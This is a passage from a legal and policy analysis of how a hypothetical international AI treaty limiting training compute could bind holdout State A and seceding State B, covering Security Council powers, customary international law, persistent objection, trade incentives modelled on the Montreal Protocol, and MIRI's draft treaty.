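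Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004, is closer to a statute than most Council decisions, which deal with a particular country or conflict. The Council had learned that the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan's network had been selling nuclear technology, and it worried that terrorists might buy it next. It declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to peace and required every state to ban private groups by law from making or acquiring them, to secure dangerous materials and to control exports. These duties have no end date and apply equally to states that never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

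A resolution on this model could require every government to prohibit unlicensed training above a fixed amount of computing. Nearly all UN members have reported to the Council's committee on what they have done under Resolution 1540, though a report is only weak evidence that a country enforces its laws. The resolution does not limit governments' own weapons, which probably helped it pass. All five permanent members had nuclear weapons, as did Pakistan, which was on the Council and voted in favour.

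The veto is the largest obstacle to using this method against State A. A binding decision needs nine votes in favour, and China, France, Russia, Britain or the United States can block it by voting against it. These permanent members can veto enforcement measures against themselves or their allies. Among the states that might stay outside an AI treaty, those most able to build dangerous systems are therefore some of the hardest for the Council to bind.

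The Council must also find a threat to the peace before it can use its enforcement powers. It has broad discretion, and Resolution 1540 shows that it can treat a general danger as a threat without naming a culprit. State A could still reasonably object that Clause 1 lets the parties keep building large models under licence while they call State A's models a danger to the world. The parties would have to argue that the danger lies in the lack of a licence and inspections. State A might respond by setting up its own licensing office.

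Several governments objected to Resolution 1540 because they did not think the Council should make general laws. On this view, members gave the Council power to deal with emergencies, and a standing rule for all countries should come from a treaty that each can refuse. India told the Council that it would not accept outside standards on matters that belonged to its parliament. Defenders of the resolution answered that the danger was urgent and that negotiating a treaty would have taken years. That argument would be harder to make for a permanent AI treaty, because the treaty would already exist and the Council would be asked to impose it on State A, which had refused to join.

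A resolution can last a long time because the Council would need a new decision to repeal it, which any permanent member could veto. A permanent member that favoured the training limit could therefore keep it in force against State A even after most Council members no longer supported it.

### What the parties could impose on State A

The table assumes that State A belongs to the UN, has no veto and has no permanent member protecting it.

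| Clause | State A accepts in writing | Objective regime | Recognition of the organisation | Security Council |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Training limit | Yes | Only outside State A, as in Antarctica | No | Yes |
| 2. Inspectors | Yes | No | No duty to admit them; possible claim if State A injures one | Yes |
| 3. Budget share | Yes | No | No | Doubtful |
| 4. Court | Yes | No | No | Possible |

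The Council has imposed inspectors before. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, it ordered the country to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, and to let UN inspectors verify this. The inspectors destroyed large stocks, although Iraq often obstructed them. But Iraq had just lost a war and was under severe sanctions, and inspections may not work as well in a country under neither kind of pressure. North Korea has kept its nuclear weapons despite the Council's orders.

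The Council also made Iraq pay about $52 billion in compensation for invading Kuwait. State A could easily distinguish that case, because it would be paying the running costs of an organisation it had declined to join rather than damages.

The Council could order State A to obey the AI treaty's court, but State A might not comply. In 2005 the Council referred the situation in Darfur to the International Criminal Court and ordered Sudan, which had not joined that court, to cooperate. The court issued a warrant for President Omar al-Bashir in 2009, but he stayed in power for another ten years, and Sudan did not hand him over in that time.

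Whether a resolution covers the use of Agent D, the AI system running on servers in State A, depends on the resolution's wording. If a private company owned the servers, a rule modelled on Resolution 1540 would require State A to stop the company from using D for unlicensed training. If State A's own government ran D, the same rule would not apply. To cover that case, the Council would have to limit what governments themselves may train.

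## Turning the treaty's rules into customary law

Customary law can bind State A even if it signs nothing and the Security Council never votes. Article 38 of the Vienna Convention does not prevent a treaty rule from becoming "binding upon a third State as a customary rule of international law". A separate customary rule with the same content then binds the non-party, though the treaty itself still does not.

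### How a treaty rule becomes custom

The International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law* (2018) require two things for a rule to be customary law: a general practice and acceptance of that practice as law, often called *opinio juris*. Practice covers what governments do and say, including their laws, diplomatic letters and court rulings. It must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not last for any fixed time. Acceptance as law means that states follow the practice out of a sense of legal right or duty. Rolling out red carpets for visiting heads of state does not meet this second requirement, because no government thinks the law requires it.

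Only the practice of states, and sometimes of international organisations, can help create customary law. If every AI company in State A chose to stay below the limit in clause 1, their restraint would not count as State A's practice.

A treaty can record custom that already exists, complete a custom that has begun to form, or start a practice that later becomes custom. No customary rule limits AI training today, so clause 1 would probably have to start one.

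The example treaty's size makes it harder, in one respect, for its rules to become customary law. When the 190 parties license their large training runs, they are doing what the treaty requires. The Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* explains that complying with a treaty because it is binding is not evidence of a customary rule. Better evidence comes from non-parties that follow the rule anyway, or from parties that apply it in their dealings with non-parties. But few non-parties are left, and one of them, State A, is not following the rule.

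Near-universal membership also helps. The International Law Commission notes that it can indicate that a treaty's rules reflect custom, and cites a tribunal that reasoned this way in 2003 about the Geneva Conventions on the victims of war. The parties can add to the evidence by how they word their protests. If State A trains a very large model, a protest that calls the training unlawful supports a customary rule much more than one that only calls it dangerous.

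### Why equidistance did not bind West Germany

In the 1960s Denmark, the Netherlands and West Germany had to divide part of the North Sea seabed. Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to use equidistance, which gives each country the seabed nearer to its own coast than to its neighbour's. Article 6 of a 1958 convention on the continental shelf prescribed this method where neighbours had not agreed on a boundary and no special circumstances justified a different one. Denmark and the Netherlands were parties to the convention, but West Germany had signed and never ratified it.

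West Germany's coast curves inward between those of Denmark and the Netherlands. Equidistance lines drawn from the two ends of such a coast soon meet, so West Germany would have received a rough triangle of seabed, cut off from the middle of the sea. Denmark and the Netherlands argued that equidistance had become customary law and therefore applied to West Germany anyway.

The International Court of Justice rejected their argument in February 1969 by 11 votes to 6, according to Refworld's *Analysis of North Sea Continental Shelf Cases*. The judges accepted that a treaty rule can come to bind non-parties as custom, but said a court should not lightly conclude that this has happened.

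The judges first considered whether Article 6 could serve as a general rule of law, and doubted it. The article required neighbouring states to try to reach agreement before using equidistance, and governments still disputed what "special circumstances" meant. The convention also let states make reservations to Article 6. It allowed none to Articles 1 to 3, which set out a coastal state's basic rights over its seabed, and the judges treated those articles as reflecting existing or emerging custom. Parts of the same treaty can therefore differ in customary status. Forbidding reservations to clause 1 of the example treaty could improve that clause's chances of becoming customary law.

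The judges then said that very wide and representative participation in the treaty might be enough by itself to turn a rule into customary law, if it included the states whose interests the rule specially affected. They called the number of ratifications respectable but hardly sufficient, even allowing for landlocked states with no reason to join.

Practice since 1958 did not make up for this. The convention had been in force for less than five years. A period that short could be enough, but only if practice was extensive and virtually uniform and showed that states recognised a legal obligation. Denmark and the Netherlands could cite only about fifteen boundaries, nearly all between coasts that face each other, where equidistance rarely produces such a lopsided result. More than half of the states concerned were or soon became parties to the convention, so they were presumably just applying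 it. The judges found "not a shred of evidence" that the others thought custom required equidistance, which a government can choose simply because it is convenient.

The three countries went back to negotiating, and in 1971 they agreed on lines that gave West Germany more seabed.

### When the most affected states disagree

The Commission's commentary treats the practice of specially affected states as indispensable evidence. To identify a rule on foreign investment, for example, one has to look at both the countries that export capital and those that receive it. The commentary adds that "specially affected" does not mean powerful. For advanced AI, however, the specially affected states are largely the powerful ones, because the states most involved are those with the chips, data centres and leading companies.

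When such states disagree with the majority, a customary rule may not form, as the Court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons shows. Many governments wanted the judges to find a customary ban on using these weapons, and pointed out that no state had used one since 1945. The nuclear powers and several of their allies answered that they relied on the threat of use to deter attack. The judges found states "profoundly divided" on whether the non-use reflected a legal duty, so they could not conclude that states had accepted a ban as law.

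Governments may be heading for a similar division over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human input. In November 2026 the parties to a 1980 convention on conventional weapons met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a binding treaty on them. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which relays the Guardian's account, reports that an overwhelming majority wanted a mandate for a binding treaty. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had pushed for one within a year, while the United States had proposed five years of work towards a non-binding agreement. Russia objected, and the convention requires all 128 parties to agree, so the talks ended without a mandate.

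The parties agreed on a mandate to draft rules by consensus, without deciding whether the rules will be binding. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, reports that the talks will continue until 2028. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) cites a diplomat who complained that military powers had imposed many obstacles.

The majority could get around the consensus rule by negotiating a treaty elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did in the 1990s, but turning that treaty into customary law would be harder. The United States and Russia are among the states most involved in building these weapons. If both kept developing them while denying that any binding rule existed, state practice would be neither uniform nor representative. Countries likely to face such weapons could fairly claim to be specially affected too,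 but that would only show that the affected states disagree.

Even good behaviour by the military powers might not help create customary law. According to the Commission, a state can cancel the effect of its own practice by declaring at the time that no rule requires that practice. If the United States and Russia adopted and followed a voluntary code, they could still say they were doing so by choice.

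State A's influence on a customary training limit therefore depends on its capacity to develop AI. If it is one of the few states that can build the most advanced models, its opposition might stop the rule from forming for anyone. A medium-sized country with a few thousand chips would be much less likely to stop the rule and would have to look for an exemption.

### Rules that exist in treaty and custom at once

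Nicaragua sued the United States at the International Court of Justice in 1984 for supporting the Contra rebels and mining Nicaraguan ports. The United States had accepted the Court's jurisdiction decades earlier, with a reservation that excluded certain disputes arising under multilateral treaties. According to the summary of the Court's *Case Concerning the Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, the judges decided by 11 votes to 4 that they had to respect this reservation, so they could not decide the case under the UN Charter.

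In 1986, the International Court of Justice decided Nicaragua's use-of-force claims against the United States under customary law instead of the UN Charter. It held that the prohibition on the use of force exists in both, and that the customary rule still applies separately even where its content is the same as the Charter's. The court ruled against the United States, which later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

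States break the prohibition on force fairly often, so the judges also had to explain how it could be custom. They held that it was enough for states to generally act consistently with the rule and treat departures from it as breaches, even without "absolutely rigorous conformity". A state that breaks a rule and defends itself by claiming an exception even strengthens the rule. If State A were caught in a huge secret training run and insisted that the run had been below the limit, its denial would help the parties' case for a customary rule, whereas replying that it could train whatever it liked would weaken that case.

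The judgment also matters for parties that want to leave. If the prohibition in clause 1 became customary law, it would still bind states after they withdrew or the treaty ended. A government that successfully argued that Article 56 of the Vienna Convention allowed it to withdraw would no longer be subject to the inspectors, the budget or the court, but it would still be bound by the prohibition.

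### What the 2025 climate opinion adds

In March 2023 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions. The Court answered in *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change* (23 July 2025). Much of the opinion concerns the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. But the Court also identified two customary duties, to prevent significant harm to the environment and to cooperate in protecting it, and explained how they apply to states outside these treaties.

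Under the Nicaragua judgment, treaty rules and customary rules exist separately. Where several of them deal with the same issue, lawyers should interpret them as far as possible as one compatible set of obligations. The climate treaties, and the way states carry them out, therefore help show what the customary duties require, and those duties also guide the interpretation of the treaties.

The judges found it difficult to say in the abstract how much the treaties shape the customary duties. They said that, "at the present stage", full and good-faith compliance with the treaties "suggests" that a party substantially complies with custom. Such compliance is not proof, because the two sets of obligations are independent and do not necessarily overlap.

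Customary duties are the same for all states, whether or not they have joined the treaties. The judges thought a non-party might meet those duties, "in certain instances", by cooperating with the parties in a way equivalent to a party's cooperation. A non-party that does not cooperate in this way is not automatically in breach, but it carries the full burden of showing that its policies and practices comply with custom.

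The United States may soon be in this position. It never ratified the Kyoto Protocol, and it will be outside all three treaties once its exit from the UN climate convention takes effect. The Court did not discuss the United States or any other individual state, because the General Assembly had asked about legal consequences in general.

Similar reasoning about AI would be very useful to the parties to the example treaty, because State A would have to show how it controls large training runs. It might point to its own licensing office, which would reveal some of what the treaty's inspectors want to know. But the climate opinion rests on an existing customary duty to protect the environment and on decades of science about emissions. Supporters of an AI treaty would first have to establish a comparable duty for harm from AI, most likely by extending the general duty of states not to let their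 territory be used to injure others.

An advisory opinion does not bind any state and cannot create custom. The Commission counts the Court's decisions, including its advisory opinions, as a "subsidiary means" of determining customary rules, so they are influential evidence of what the law is. National judges and other tribunals can rely on them, and a government that rejects them has to explain why.

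The General Assembly can also request an opinion without State A's consent, which a lawsuit would require. But asking too early is risky. The 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons left the weapons' opponents with an authoritative statement that no specific customary ban on their use existed.

### Objecting in time

A state can avoid being bound by a customary rule if it is a persistent objector. Under Conclusion 15 of the Commission's text, it must object while the rule is still forming, since a later objection has no effect, and it stays exempt only while it maintains the objection. It must express the objection clearly and make it known to other states, so an internal memo is not enough. A verbal objection is sufficient, and the state does not have to answer every statement by the other side. But it must repeat the objection when silence would suggest that it had dropped it, and it has the burden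 of proving that it meets these conditions.

State A should therefore declare, early and repeatedly, that it does not regard any limit on training as law. Refusing to join the example treaty may not be enough, since a government that accepts such a limit might still stay out because it dislikes the court or the budget.

Lawyers disagree about how much this exemption is worth. Elias, in *Some Remarks on the Persistent Objector Rule in Customary International Law*, sorts them into optimists, who are the majority, and sceptics. Both rely on a 1951 case in which Britain challenged how Norway drew its coastal fishing limits. The Court found that no general rule limited the lines a state may draw across its bays to ten miles, and added that such a rule would not have applied to Norway, which had always opposed it. Optimists quote the remark about Norway, but sceptics answer that the judges did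 not need it, because they had already found that the ten-mile rule did not exist.

The sceptic Jonathan Charney found little support for the exemption in what states do. Japan resisted other countries' twelve-mile fishing zones in the 1960s, made deliberately ambiguous agreements with them, and eventually accepted the new law. The United States rejected coastal states' claims over migrating tuna and imposed trade embargoes when they seized its boats. In 1987 it signed a treaty with twelve Pacific island states that let its boats fish across ten million square miles. Elias argues that neither case refutes the exemption, since Japan became bound only when it stopped objecting and the United States gained from its dissent. But the cases suggest that an objector needs bargaining power to benefit much from its legal position, so a small State A might keep its exemption and still give in.

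### New states and the case for withdrawal

State B cannot use this exemption if a customary limit forms in year 20, because State B does not exist until year 30. *Withdrawing from Customary International Law* (2010) summarises the usual view that new states are bound by existing customary rules and that no state may withdraw from one unilaterally. Custom is much stricter for new states than the clean slate rule, which lets a new state decide whether to take on its predecessor's treaties.

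The strictness has practical reasons. State B needs customary law from its first day to protect its borders and diplomats, and it could hardly demand that others respect those rules while rejecting the ones it disliked. An exemption for new states would also give a region that wanted to escape a rule a reason to secede.

Still, the result looks odd. State A could have joined the treaty but refused, and it is free of the customary rule because it objected in time, while State B is bound even though it never had a chance to join or object. Abolishing the persistent objector's exemption would remove the difference, but it would also let a majority bind a minority that had opposed the rule throughout. The alternative is to let states opt out later.

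Bradley and Gulati (2010), in *Withdrawing from International Custom*, argue that states should have more freedom to opt out of customary law. They call the usual ban on withdrawal the "Mandatory View" and ask why states can often leave a treaty they negotiated and ratified but can never leave an unwritten rule. The contrast is harder to defend now that treaties and custom cover so many of the same subjects. They also suspect that the Mandatory View caught on partly as a way to bind "uncivilized" states to law that a few Western powers had worked out. They accept that some areas of custom may need limits on opting out, but find the Mandatory View difficult to justify as a general rule.

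Under their alternative, the "Default View", a state could opt out unilaterally when doing so would not injure another nation, as Brewster describes it in *Withdrawing from Custom*. *Treaty Denunciation and "Withdrawal" from Customary International Law* (2011) objects that states could then abandon even rules they had approved, long after other states had come to rely on them. Allowing states to opt out might also discourage new custom from forming. A government that accepts a burdensome restraint expects to benefit later from the restraint of others, and it has less reason to accept one if they can drop out.

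Under the Default View, State A and State B probably could not opt out of a customary training limit. The case for such a limit is that one country's dangerous model could harm people everywhere, so opting out could injure other nations. State B could reply that a model that has harmed nobody has caused no injury. The outcome would then depend on whether creating a serious risk counts as an injury.

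### Peremptory norms

Persistent objection does not protect a state from a peremptory norm. A norm is peremptory under Article 53 of the Vienna Convention only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as law and as a rule that permits no exceptions. The Commission takes "as a whole" to mean a very large and representative majority, so State A could not block a peremptory norm by voting no.

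Very few rules have reached this rank. Elias called the category "largely an empty box". In 2022 the Commission published a non-exhaustive list of eight examples: the prohibitions of aggression, genocide, crimes against humanity, racial discrimination and apartheid, slavery, and torture; the basic rules of humanitarian law; and the right of self-determination.

Clause 1 is a poor candidate to join them, because the parties to the example treaty may want to raise the training limit by agreement, and they issue licences to exceed it, whereas international law forbids states to permit slavery even by agreement. A ban on deliberately building an AI system to exterminate people would be a better candidate, though the existing ban on genocide would presumably cover much of that.

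### Which clauses could become custom

Clause 1 combines a general prohibition with a number. The prohibition is roughly that nobody may train the most powerful AI systems without public control. This kind of rule can become custom, but the number would be harder to establish that way.

Exact figures sometimes become custom. Coastal states may now claim a territorial sea of up to twelve nautical miles, whether or not they have joined the Law of the Sea Convention. But many of those states wanted the twelve miles for themselves, and the figure has not had to change as ships improved. The ten-mile limit for bays did not qualify as custom in 1951 because some states used it and others used different limits. Existing proposals for AI agreements would ban training above limits that differ by up to a factor of a thousand. If national laws varied as widely, no single figure would become custom.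 Whenever the parties voted to lower their limit, any customary figure would stay at the old level until states generally had changed their practice.

State A would then be left with a vague duty. Similarly, under the climate opinion, custom requires a state to assess the environmental risks of a hazardous project but does not specify the scope and content of the assessment. However, the judges said that the climate treaties set standards that help to identify how much care custom requires, and a future court might likewise treat the numerical limit in clause 1 as evidence of what a careful government would license. State A could try to show that it had controlled the danger in another way.

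Clauses 2, 3 and 4 depend on the treaty's own institutions. If 190 states admit the inspectors and pay their shares, that shows only that members meet their obligations. It is not evidence that a non-party owes money to an organisation it never joined.

The court in clause 4 would also have no power over a state that has not accepted its jurisdiction, even when the most fundamental rules are at stake. In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda at the International Court of Justice on claims including genocide. Rwanda had joined the Genocide Convention with a reservation against the article that sends disputes to the Court. In 2006 the judges confirmed that the prohibition of genocide is peremptory, but ruled that they had no jurisdiction over the case. Even if a customary limit on AI training did bind State A, the treaty's court would need State A's consent to rule on a breach.

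## Making membership worth more than staying out

Even if no legal rule binds State A, the parties to the example treaty can still put it at a disadvantage for staying outside. If the disadvantage is large enough, State A may choose to join and so consent to all four clauses.

One of Bostrom's examples of a singleton is an extreme version of this idea: a moral code whose followers give one another preferential treatment. As the code spreads, outsiders have fewer partners who treat them well, until adopting it may be in their own interest. The code could then become universal even though nobody had the authority to impose it. Bostrom says this would require that enough agents had already accepted the code and that monitoring and enforcing compliance was feasible. Even a universal code would be a singleton only if it prescribed enough to coordinate the behaviour of world society towards common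 goals.

The parties to a treaty can favour one another in trade. A customs office can easily look up whether a country is a party, but it can't easily tell whether the country complies. If parties that cheat keep their trade privileges, a government can sign, collect the benefits and still train whatever AI systems it likes.

### How the ozone treaty shut out non-parties

The Montreal Protocol restricts chemicals such as CFCs, which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foams. The 1987 text of UNEP's *Article 4* gave parties one year from the treaty's entry into force to ban imports of these chemicals from non-parties. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty could not export them to non-parties. The article also provided for a ban on importing products that contained the chemicals.

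The protocol limits each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports. Starting in 1993, developed countries could no longer subtract exports to non-parties, according to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997). If a country made 100 tonnes and sold 30 to a non-party, its consumption was now counted as 100 tonnes instead of 70. The rule was meant to give exporters a reason to press their customers to join.

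The Montreal Protocol's membership grew from 46 countries at the start to every country in the world in 2009, according to the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story*. The OECD counted 163 parties in 1997. India at first resisted joining because it planned to make and use more CFCs. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* reports that India signed in 1992, as its potential export market shrank and the parties promised to help pay for the phase-out.

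It is hard to say how much of this growth the trade restrictions caused. Duncan Brack, who studied them in detail in 1996, concluded that they helped significantly to attract members. But the parties also agreed in 1990 to pay developing countries' compliance costs, and rich countries had put $2.27 billion into the fund for this by July 2007. Alternatives to CFCs also proved cheaper than industry had predicted, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell the replacements.

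None of these explanations is enough alone. The fund can't explain why rich countries joined, since they pay into it. Cheap substitutes made joining less costly, but a government could have bought them without joining. India faced both the trade restrictions and the promise of money, so its decision doesn't show how much each mattered. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) calls the trade restriction the main incentive to join and comply, but he also describes the conditions for protecting the ozone layer as unusually favourable. An AI treaty would lack some of those conditions. For example, nobody sells a harmless substitute for the most capable AI models.

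### Outsiders that follow the rules

The ozone treaty exempted some non-parties from its trade controls. According to a memo from the Global Atmosphere Division, non-parties could avoid the controls if they told the secretariat they were in full compliance and supplied the relevant data by 31 March 1993. UNEP's *Decisions on non-Parties in compliance with the Protocol* includes a decision applying the exemption clause to Colombia.

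Fisheries treaties give a formal status to outsiders that follow their rules. Under a 1995 UN agreement on fish stocks that cross maritime boundaries, only states that join the regional fisheries body, or agree to apply its conservation rules, may fish the stocks it manages. The Atlantic tuna commission recognises "cooperating" non-members, including Taiwan. It also restricts trade with outsiders that ignore its rules. In the 1990s it told its members to stop importing bluefin tuna from Belize, Honduras and Panama, and all three later joined. The pressure was strong because Japan, a member, bought much of the world's bluefin.

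The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade in chemicals according to how dangerous they are. Parties may transfer the chemicals on its two most restricted lists only to other parties. They can sell more common industrial chemicals to a non-party if its government certifies that they are for permitted uses. Egypt, Israel and North Korea have stayed out anyway, presumably because their governments care more about security than about buying these chemicals. Syria joined in 2013, but under the threat of American air strikes, and international inspectors later found that its air force had used chemical weapons again.

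### When joining pays

Barrett's *International Cooperation and the International Commons* argues that a treaty has to be self-enforcing, because states join voluntarily and no third party can effectively enforce it. States must find it in their own interest to join and to carry out any threat against those that do not. Without such a threat, a state may do best by staying out and benefiting from the restraint of others. Trade sanctions on non-parties change this, because each state then prefers to join if enough others do.

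Suppose a state loses 20 units by joining a treaty, while an outsider loses 4 units of trade for each existing member. If the treaty has *n* members, a state that stays out loses 4*n* units. Joining is better when 4*n* is greater than 20, which means the treaty has more than five members. A self-sufficient state might lose only 1 unit per member by staying out, so joining is better for it only when there are more than twenty members.

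| Members already in | Ordinary outsider loses | Does joining pay? | Self-sufficient outsider loses | Does joining pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | No | 3 | No |
| 5 | 20 | Break-even | 5 | No |
| 6 | 24 | Yes | 6 | No |
| 20 | 80 | Yes | 20 | Break-even |
| 21 | 84 | Yes | 21 | Yes |
| 190 | 760 | Yes | 190 | Yes |

The founders cannot rely on this incentive. When three states have joined, a fourth would give up 20 to avoid losing 12, so it needs another reason to join, such as fear of what unrestricted AI training could do. Once membership passes the threshold, each new member increases what the remaining states lose by staying out. The treaty can also unravel if enough members leave together.

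The example leaves out trade between non-members, which a state would lose by joining if the treaty banned all trade with non-members. This hardly matters when 190 states have joined, but a large rival bloc would raise the threshold.

The ban also creates no wealth. An ordinary outsider that joins a treaty with 190 members keeps 760 units of trade, but it had that trade before the treaty existed. Unless it values the training limit or receives some other benefit, it ends up 20 units worse off than if nobody had made the treaty. Joining can still be sensible for such a government, even though it would prefer that the treaty did not exist.

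### Why the strongest holdout is the hardest to move

By these numbers, even a self-sufficient State A should have joined the example treaty long ago, since it loses 190 units by staying out and only 20 by joining. If it is still outside, its actual losses must be different. It might lose less than about 0.1 units per member by staying out, or far more than 20 units by joining. Both are plausible for a country that makes its own chips and has leading AI companies, because it needs little from the parties and the treaty would require it to limit a technology in which it is ahead.

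The parties could respond by banning more kinds of trade, but a total ban on trade with a large economy would hurt them too. Barrett argues that threats usually become less credible as they become more severe. The ozone restrictions were credible mainly because they also protected the countries that imposed them. Without restrictions, production would have moved to non-parties, a problem known as leakage. Parties to an AI treaty would have a similar reason to stop selling chips to State A, since they don't want large training runs to move there, but much less reason to stop selling it wheat or medicines.

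A threat that works also never has to be carried out. Barrett notes that the ozone treaty's parties did not need to impose their trade restrictions. But State A might test the threat, and each party would then have to decide whether to give up its own trade.

Barrett writes that cooperation is often hardest when the gains from it are greatest, because deterring free riders then takes stiffer penalties. This could be true of advanced AI, since the more a state expects to gain by training alone, the stiffer the penalty the parties have to threaten.

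Barrett concludes that a treaty must get states to join, get them to comply, and still require them to change their behaviour substantially. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases didn't get the United States to join. Canada did join, but its emissions in 2005 were 30 per cent above its target. Drafters may be tempted to weaken a treaty to attract a strong holdout. Exempting State A's existing laboratories from clause 1, for example, would make State A easier to persuade but would defeat the purpose of having it join.

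### What the draft AI treaty does to outsiders

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, has drafted a treaty that relies on benefits and penalties. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes a version in which the United States and China start the agreement and other countries join later. Another version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a book by two MIRI researchers, invites all states from the start.

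In the annotated draft, only parties may own or operate AI chips that could lead to superintelligence if unsupervised. Requests to transfer AI chips, or the machines that make them, to non-parties face a "presumption of denial". Parties can normally buy chips from one another, although an international agency tracks every sale. The agency is more cautious about transfers of chip-making equipment, even between parties, because a country could join, build factories and then withdraw.

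Non-parties could still rent computing power located in a party's territory, where the agency would monitor its use. If that proved too generous, the parties could ban remote access as well.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that joining could bring access to the coalition's computers for beneficial uses, and technical help for poorer countries. Parties could ban imports of AI services from non-parties, so companies there would lose customers as well as suppliers. Parties would also forbid their own citizens and companies to fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research anywhere, to stop laboratories from moving abroad to avoid the ban.

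If a state, party or not, appears to be trying to build superintelligence, the annotated draft allows sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, parties may sabotage or bomb the facilities involved. They must explain publicly what they are targeting and what would make them stop, and they may not use the operation to take territory or change a government. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters under the agency's supervision, and it can still become a target afterwards.

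### The case for these measures and the objections

The case for pressuring outsiders depends on how quickly they could catch up. In 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, the next closest developer might catch up in a couple of years.

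Parties could also leave the treaty because they expect an outsider to overtake them. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a non-party that gets enough chips for the largest permitted training run and starts building a data centre. The fastest such construction so far took about four months, so Finke recommends the same notice period for withdrawal. Under MIRI's 12-month notice period, the outsider could finish the data centre and use it before a law-abiding party was free to respond in kind. Denying chips to outsiders makes this less likely, which also helps keep existing parties in the treaty.

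The law allows quite a lot of pressure on states to join a treaty, though critics can object that consent under pressure is not real consent. The Vienna Convention's rule against treaties obtained by force does not cover economic pressure. Developing countries tried to have it included, but the conference that adopted the Convention condemned it only in a separate declaration. State A's accession would therefore probably be valid if it joined to buy chips. But a reluctant member could argue that it joined under an unlawful threat, because MIRI's draft keeps the military option in the same treaty as the trade measures.

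Even if a state's consent is valid, the pressure to give it could be unfair. Barrett argues that sanctions are acceptable only against free riders, meaning states that benefit from others' efforts without contributing. A country that does not care about the problem is not free riding, and it may need to be compensated for the pressure to be fair. Supporters of an AI treaty would answer that everyone benefits from preventing a catastrophe, but a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated would disagree. Barrett asks who has the right to decide what another country ought to do.

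Trade law is a smaller obstacle. Barrett thought the ozone restrictions violated the world trade system's principle of non-discrimination, although no country had complained. An AI treaty's parties could invoke the exception for essential security interests, or ask the World Trade Organization's members for a waiver. The members granted one in 2003 for a scheme that bans trade in rough diamonds with countries outside it. A waiver needs the approval of three quarters of the members, which the parties to a treaty could probably secure if there were 190 of them.

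The risk of war is the most serious objection. MIRI's draft forbids parties to treat a measured attack under its rules as a provocation or to retaliate against it. State A is not a party, so this rule does not bind it, and it could treat an air strike on its data centres as an act of war. The draft presents such strikes as self-defence, but the UN Charter's article on self-defence refers to an armed attack, and many governments reject the idea that a state may strike first against a distant danger. If State A has nuclear weapons, a strike might also cause a catastrophe.

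MIRI replies that states may attack a superintelligence project whether or not a treaty mentions it, and that written rules could limit the damage. It cites Iran and North Korea as examples of pressure on outsiders and violators, but these cases offer limited reassurance that such pressure works. Sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and Iran's nuclear programme continued for years after sabotage destroyed many of its centrifuges.

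### State A and State B

The parties' best approach to State A depends on whether it can make advanced chips. If it imports them, the parties can refuse to sell, which is a strong measure that doesn't require a wider trade war. Nearly all the machines that print the most advanced chips come from one Dutch company, so this measure depends far more on a few treaty members than on the rest. State A's existing chips would also wear out or become obsolete.

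The pressure may weaken as algorithms improve. MIRI's report cites a trend in which the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, if 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips need two years to train a model now, the same chips could train it in about three days five years from now. The draft restricts research partly for this reason, but it can't forbid State A's scientists to continue that research. A ban on chip sales therefore gives the parties time to persuade State A, but they can't count on it for as long as a permanent treaty is supposed to last.

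They could also let State A comply without joining. It would observe the training limit, admit inspectors and keep its access to chips, but it would not pay into the budget or accept the court's jurisdiction. MIRI's annotated draft suggests a similar arrangement for Taiwan, which already allows international inspections of its nuclear facilities although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The offer might secure clauses 1 and 2. But if it is too attractive, existing parties will ask why they are paying for an organisation whose benefits State A gets for free.

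These measures would not necessarily stop State A from running Agent D on servers it already has. Under a ban on importing AI services, D's operator would lose its customers in 190 countries. That loss might matter a great deal if the operator is a company, but it might matter very little if the operator is an army.

State B faces the same incentives. If it is a non-party when it becomes independent, it could lose 760 units of trade immediately, and unlike State A it may have no chip industry or reserves. It would probably join as soon as it could. The drafters should give it an accession clause and a grace period, so that it doesn't lose its chip supply while it is still electing a parliament. It would have little bargaining power unless it had inherited something the other states badly wanted to control, as Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan had when other governments offered them inducements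 to give up Soviet nuclear weapons.

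## Carrying the treaty over to new states

State B secedes from a party to the example treaty in year 30. If it inherits the treaty, nobody has to persuade it to join. Whether it does depends on the law of state succession, which covers cases where one state replaces another in responsibility for a territory's international relations. That law is unsettled. In *What Happens Next?*, Devaney (2020) expects that most international lawyers would shrug if asked which treaties bind a seceding state on its first day.

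The answer depends partly on how the new state comes about:

- **Decolonisation.** A dependent territory becomes independent, as Nigeria did in 1960.
- **Secession.** Part of a state breaks away and the old state carries on, as Sudan did after South Sudan left in 2011.
- **Dissolution.** The old state disappears, as Czechoslovakia did at the end of 1992.
- **Merger.** Two states become one, as Tanganyika and Zanzibar did when they formed Tanzania in 1964.

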